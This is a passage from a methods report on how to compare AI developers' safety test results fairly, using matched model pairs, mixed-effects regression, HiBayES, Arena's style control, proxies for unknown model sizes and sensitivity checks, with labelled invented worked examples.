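Testers can remove many differences before any analysis, most simply by giving every model the same prompts and settings. Nakao and Takemoto did this, and turned off extended reasoning for every model except the Gemini Pro ones, where it can't be turned off. Wang and colleagues measured capability in the same way, giving every model the same 500 MMLU questions instead of relying on developers' published scores.

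Testers should also decide in advance which models to include, using a rule that does not depend on the safety results. For example, they could include the newest large model and the newest small model from every developer above a certain market share. In the last stage of their study, Wang and colleagues listed 17 candidate models beforehand and included those whose test runs worked, regardless of their scores.

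The tests and scoring rules should also stay the same, though operators sometimes have good reason to change them. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a measure of how well AI agents respond to correction. It originally counted only how often an agent fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so agents that made fewer mistakes had fewer chances to score. Arena changed the measure in September, explained why and promised to recalculate earlier scores. Without that recalculation, a model could appear to improve only because the definition changed.

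A plan should also say what happens if the scoring is unreliable. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked whether models do better on public programming tasks because they have memorised the solutions. One of their two tests used an automatic scorer, and they agreed to draw conclusions from that test only if the scorer proved accurate against human labels. It did not, so they left that question unresolved. But their plan set no numerical threshold for accuracy, which would have left room for argument in a closer case.

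Yang and colleagues' other test shows how to build matched pairs. They paired benchmark tasks with similar bug fixes from the same software project. The two fixes in a pair had to be less than about a year apart, and could differ by at most one in the number of files changed and by at most 200 words in description length. The researchers chose the pairs before seeing any model's answers, and found a match for 199 of 200 tasks. They then compared the two groups on ten characteristics. The standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, was below 0.20 for all ten.

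Safety testers could pair models in the same way, matching each model from developer A with one of similar size and age from developer B before looking at any safety scores. OpenAI's gpt-oss and DeepSeek's R1-0528, two open-weight models of similar capability released ten weeks apart, come close to such a pair. A matched comparison can still be inconclusive. In 100 of Yang and colleagues' pairs, GPT-4.1 found the right file 10 points more often on the benchmark tasks, but the 95% interval ran from −3 to +23 points.

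Random assignment is better than matching where testers can use it. On its agent leaderboard, Arena randomly picks the model for each user session, so the models should get similar users and tasks on average, even in ways nobody has measured. This allows a strong comparison of products, but it does not help with the claim about developers, because Arena cannot randomly assign a model's size, age or training.

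Testers should run both closed and open-weight models with and without safeguards to separate the effects of training from those of filters. In the earlier example, closed model X has an unsafe rate of 25% alone and 5% behind its developer's filter, so the filter stops 80% of X's harmful answers. Open-weight model Y has an unsafe rate of 15% alone. If Y had a filter that also stopped 80%, its rate would fall to 3%, below X's 5%.

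| | No filter | With a filter |
|---|---|---|
| X (closed) | 25% | 5% |
| Y (open-weight) | 15% | 3% |

Testers can add a filter to an open-weight model themselves, but they need the developer's permission to remove one from a closed model. CAISI had unfiltered versions of several closed models for its capability tests, so developers sometimes agree.

Repeated runs measure how much a score changes when testers rerun the same model, which a single run cannot show. They also distinguish between models with the same average. Suppose two models both have an unsafe rate of 20%, but one always fails on the same 20 of 100 requests, while the other fails on every request a fifth of the time. An attacker who tries each request five times will succeed on 20% of requests with the first model and about 67% with the second (1 − 0.8⁵).

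### A regression for safety results

After these steps, developers' models will usually still differ in size and date. A mixed-effects logistic regression can adjust for both:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × size + β₂ × date + γ(developer) + u(model) + v(item)

Here p is the probability that a particular model responds unsafely to a particular item (a prompt). The left side is the logarithm of the odds.

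| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β₀ | Log-odds for a typical model from a reference developer on a typical prompt |
| β₁ × size | Change for each tenfold increase in parameters |
| β₂ × date | Change for each year of release date |
| γ(developer) | Difference from the reference developer at the same size and date |
| u(model) | How far this model departs from what its developer, size and date predict |
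| v(item) | How readily this prompt draws unsafe responses from models in general |

The claim about developers concerns γ. The model term keeps the regression from treating 300 answers by one model as 300 independent pieces of evidence about its developer. The item term accounts for prompts that succeed against almost all models or almost none.

Analysts can give each developer its own fixed level because most developers have models of several sizes and dates. A model's size never changes, so if every model also had its own fixed level, the regression could not estimate the effect of size. Analysts therefore treat the model terms as random draws from a normal distribution and estimate its standard deviation, σ.

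In the following invented example, all prompts are equally difficult and the models fit the equation exactly.

| Model | Parameters | Year | Unsafe rate | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 billion | 2024 | 67% | 2 |
| A2 | 10 billion | 2024 | 50% | 1 |
| A3 | 10 billion | 2025 | 33% | 1/2 |
| B1 | 10 billion | 2025 | 50% | 1 |
| B2 | 100 billion | 2025 | 33% | 1/2 |
| B3 | 100 billion | 2026 | 20% | 1/4 |

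A's models average 50% and B's average 34%, so A looks less safe before adjustment. The adjustment can be done by hand by comparing pairs of models. A1 and A2 differ only in size, as do B1 and B2, and in both pairs the odds halve with a tenfold increase, so β₁ is log(1/2), or −0.69. A2 and A3 differ only in date, as do B2 and B3, and the odds halve in a year, so β₂ is also −0.69. A3 and B1 have the same size and date, and A3's odds are half of B1's, so γ for A is −0.69 too, with B as the reference developer.

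To turn this back into rates, an analyst can use the equation to predict each developer's rate at all six combinations of size and date in the table, then average each developer's predictions.

| | Raw average | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 50% | 36% |
| Developer B | 34% | 50% |

A 16-point disadvantage for A becomes a 14-point advantage. The reversal is only as reliable as the equation, which assumes that size and date have the same effects for both developers and that these effects are linear on the log-odds scale.

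Real models also scatter around the line. In the hospital-robot study, open-weight models of the same size and age varied with a standard deviation of about 15 points, or roughly 0.7 in log-odds. With that much scatter, the 95% interval for our six models would run from A having about a twelfth of B's odds to nearly three times B's odds. We would need about 80 models with this mix of sizes and dates to have an 80% chance of detecting a true halving of the odds. If A's and B's models had the same mix, about 32 would be enough.

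The difference between 80 and 32 comes from using unmatched rosters. Yang and colleagues set a limit of 0.20 standard deviations, and by their measure A's and B's models are 1.7 apart in both size and date. Testers who can choose a matched roster should do so, even if they also plan to run a regression.

Such regressions are common in other fields, and NIST has recommended them for AI tests. Keller and colleagues applied them to 22 leading models on three capability benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes that work, the regressions gave more precise results than simple averages in many cases. They require more assumptions, but analysts can check some of these against the data. They also estimate the difficulty of each item, which is useful in itself. On a set of graduate-level science questions, these estimates had little relation to the difficulty labels the question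 writers had assigned. Safety testers could look for similar mismatches, such as prompts that experts consider extreme but most models refuse easily, or the reverse.

### HiBayES and style control

Two existing systems show that evaluators can do this in practice, although neither was designed to compare developers' safety. The first, *HiBayES* from the UK AI Security Institute (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), is a method and free software for nested regressions. It is Bayesian, which means that analysts first state how plausible they consider different values, called a prior, and then update it with the data.

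The first example involves a composition effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions correctly and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. The HiBayES estimate of overall performance is about two thirds, midway between the two scores.

In another example, four models attempted each of the 165 agent tasks in GAIA about ten times. They tended to succeed on every attempt at a task or fail on every one. UK AISI's *HiBayES* page reports that a regression that allows each task its own success rate fitted these results better than one that does not. Safety results often have the same pattern.

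Luettgau and colleagues mention model families and developers as possible sources of variation, but their worked examples have no terms for developer, size or date. Analysts would have to add these, and could also add a term for the judge. The UK AI Security Institute has proposed regressions that estimate a judge model's biases, such as favouring models from its own family, while comparing the models being judged.

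One rule in HiBayES is unsuitable for comparing developers. Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if the narrower of their two intervals lies entirely within the wider one. Suppose developer A's unsafe rate has an interval of 18% to 22%, and developer B has so few models that its interval runs from 5% to 45%. They would count as equivalent under this rule, even though B's rate could be twice A's. A safer rule is to fix a margin in advance, such as 5 percentage points, and declare two developers equivalent only if the whole interval for the difference between their rates falls within that margin.

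Chatbot Arena's style control is the second precedent. Voters on the leaderboard may prefer long, neatly formatted answers regardless of content. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that then ran the leaderboard, added style to the regression that produces the scores:

log-odds that model i beats model j = strength of i − strength of j + γ × difference in style

LMSYS measured the difference in length as the gap between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, then rescaled it. Before rescaling, answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS did the same for headers, bold text and lists. Each unit of the rescaled difference in length raised the odds of winning by about 28%, compared with 3% or less for each formatting feature.

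The adjustment moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Other leaderboards have adopted similar controls. Scale AI's preference leaderboard, for example, adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

Whether these adjustments are right depends on why a feature such as length is related to the score. LMSYS points out that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, in which case adjusting for length removes some of the real difference in quality. The problem would be worse in a safety test, because refusals are usually short and adjusting for length would remove much of the difference between a model that refuses and one that complies.

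An adjustment that works on one test may fail on another. In August 2025, Arena found that style had different effects on its web search leaderboard, and went back to unadjusted scores there. In May 2026, it added two terms to the regressions for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards. One corrects for voters favouring the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage that models had when the earlier part of a conversation came from a model by the same developer.

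Style control also has the advantage that the same model writes long answers in some contests and short ones in others, so millions of votes help to estimate the effect of length. A safety regression lacks this advantage because each model's size and release date are fixed. Testers can get more evidence about the effects of size and release date only by adding models, not prompts.

### Models of unknown size

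The regression needs a size for every model, but most closed developers do not publish one. Analysts can use several substitutes.

| Substitute | Main fault |
|---|---|
| Product tier, such as Haiku or Opus | Ranks models within a developer, but not across developers |
| Price per token | Also reflects profit margins, discounts and efficiency |
| Speed of output | Also depends on hardware and how busy the service is |
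| Estimated training compute | Outsiders' estimates for closed models can be far off |
| Capability score | Also reflects training methods and release date, and may be a mediator |

Errors in a substitute weaken the adjustment. Suppose B's models are on average ten times as large as A's, and this difference alone lowers their unsafe rate by 10 percentage points. If half the variation in the substitute for size is random error, the regression will estimate only about half the true effect of size. It will therefore remove about 5 of the 10 points and wrongly attribute the other 5 to B's training.

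Published sizes can also be ambiguous, as with DeepSeek R1. DeepSeek V3.2 has 685 billion parameters in total but uses 37 billion at a time. If the odds halve with each tenfold increase in size, as in the invented example, the choice between these two figures changes the model's predicted odds by a factor of 2.4.

When a closed model's size is unknown, the best response is to repeat the analysis with the smallest and largest plausible sizes, such as 300 billion and 3,000 billion parameters. If the gap between developers has the same sign at both sizes, the model's exact size does not matter. If the sign changes, the data cannot support a claim about developers that depends on adjusting for size.

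### Sensitivity checks

The same approach works for other doubtful choices. Analysts change one choice at a time and see whether the conclusion holds.

Leaving out each developer in turn shows whether a result depends on one company. Wang and colleagues did this for the relationship between capability and scores on R-Judge, the test of recognising unsafe records. The correlation between MMLU and R-Judge's official score stayed between 0.72 and 0.82 whichever of nine developers they left out. The correlation between GPQA and the share of harmless records recognised ranged from −0.24 to +0.21, so its direction depended on which developer was left out.

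Counting all missing answers as safe, and then all of them as harmful, gives worst-case bounds on each model's rate of harmful answers. Some rankings hold anywhere within those bounds. Suppose that out of 100 requests, model A gives 10 harmful answers and 5 unreadable ones, and model B gives 18 harmful and 10 unreadable. A's rate is between 10% and 15%, and B's is between 18% and 28%, so A is safer by at least 3 percentage points whatever the unreadable answers contained.

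These bounds are often too wide to show which model is safer, because they allow for every missing answer from one model to be harmful and every missing answer from the other to be safe. But if the ranking stays the same throughout the bounds, missing data can't explain it.

The third check is to vary which models are included. Analysts could run the comparison with all models, with only the newest from each family, and with only flagship models, and report all three results. In the invented regression example, dropping A1, the oldest and smallest model, lowers A's raw average from 50% to 42%. The adjusted comparison does not change, because the example's six models fit the equation exactly. With real data it would also change, and a large change would be a warning that the result depends on which models are included.

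An adjusted result can also stay the same when the only direct evidence for it is removed. If we drop A3 and B1, the only two models that match in size and date, the equation still gives A half the odds of B. But A then has only models from 2024, and B has only larger models from 2025 and 2026, so the result relies entirely on extrapolation. A sensitivity check should therefore report how much the rosters overlap in size and date, as well as how much the estimate changes.

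### The problem of too few developers

Only a handful of companies build leading models, and many have released only a few, so the methods above may need more data than will ever exist. This is a serious problem for only some claims.

Product claims do not depend on the number of developers. A claim about two particular developers depends on how many comparable models they have. Suppose testers form six matched pairs, and developer A's model is safer in every one. If the developers were equally good and the pairs were independent, either developer would have the safer model in all six pairs only about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). With five pairs, the figure is about 6%. Models from the same developer often share a base or training data, so the evidence would be somewhat weaker than under independence, but it is not rare for a developer to have six suitable models.

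Comparing models from the same developer is another way to avoid the problem. Nakao and Takemoto paired 14 medical models with their originals, and these pairs provide evidence about later training even though few organisations made the medical models. A developer could provide better evidence by training the same base model with and without a particular safety method and letting outsiders test both versions.

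Claims about types of model are harder to support. In the hospital-robot study, the three closed families had lower average violation rates than the three largest open-weight families. If each family counts as one observation, that split would occur by chance one time in 20. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, but six families are far too few to adjust for size, date and developer.

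Bayesian methods are a common suggestion for small samples. *HiBayES* promotes them for tests with fewer than 20 data points. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a software package that uses conventional statistics, but it agrees that Bayesian methods are more principled for small studies. With few models, however, the result depends heavily on the prior. The model comparison in *HiBayES* uses a prior under which the standard deviation between models is unlikely to exceed about 0.2 in log-odds. This prior did no harm because each model had answered thousands of questions.

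Applying a similar prior to developers would have a much larger effect. Suppose a developer has three models whose log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.7. Under partial pooling, if developers differ by a standard deviation of only 0.1, the developer's own average gets about 6% of the weight and the average across all developers gets the rest. If developers differ by a standard deviation of 1.0, its own average gets about 86%. Analysts who use a Bayesian method should show results under several priors. If the ranking of developers changes with the prior, too few models have been tested to rank the developers.
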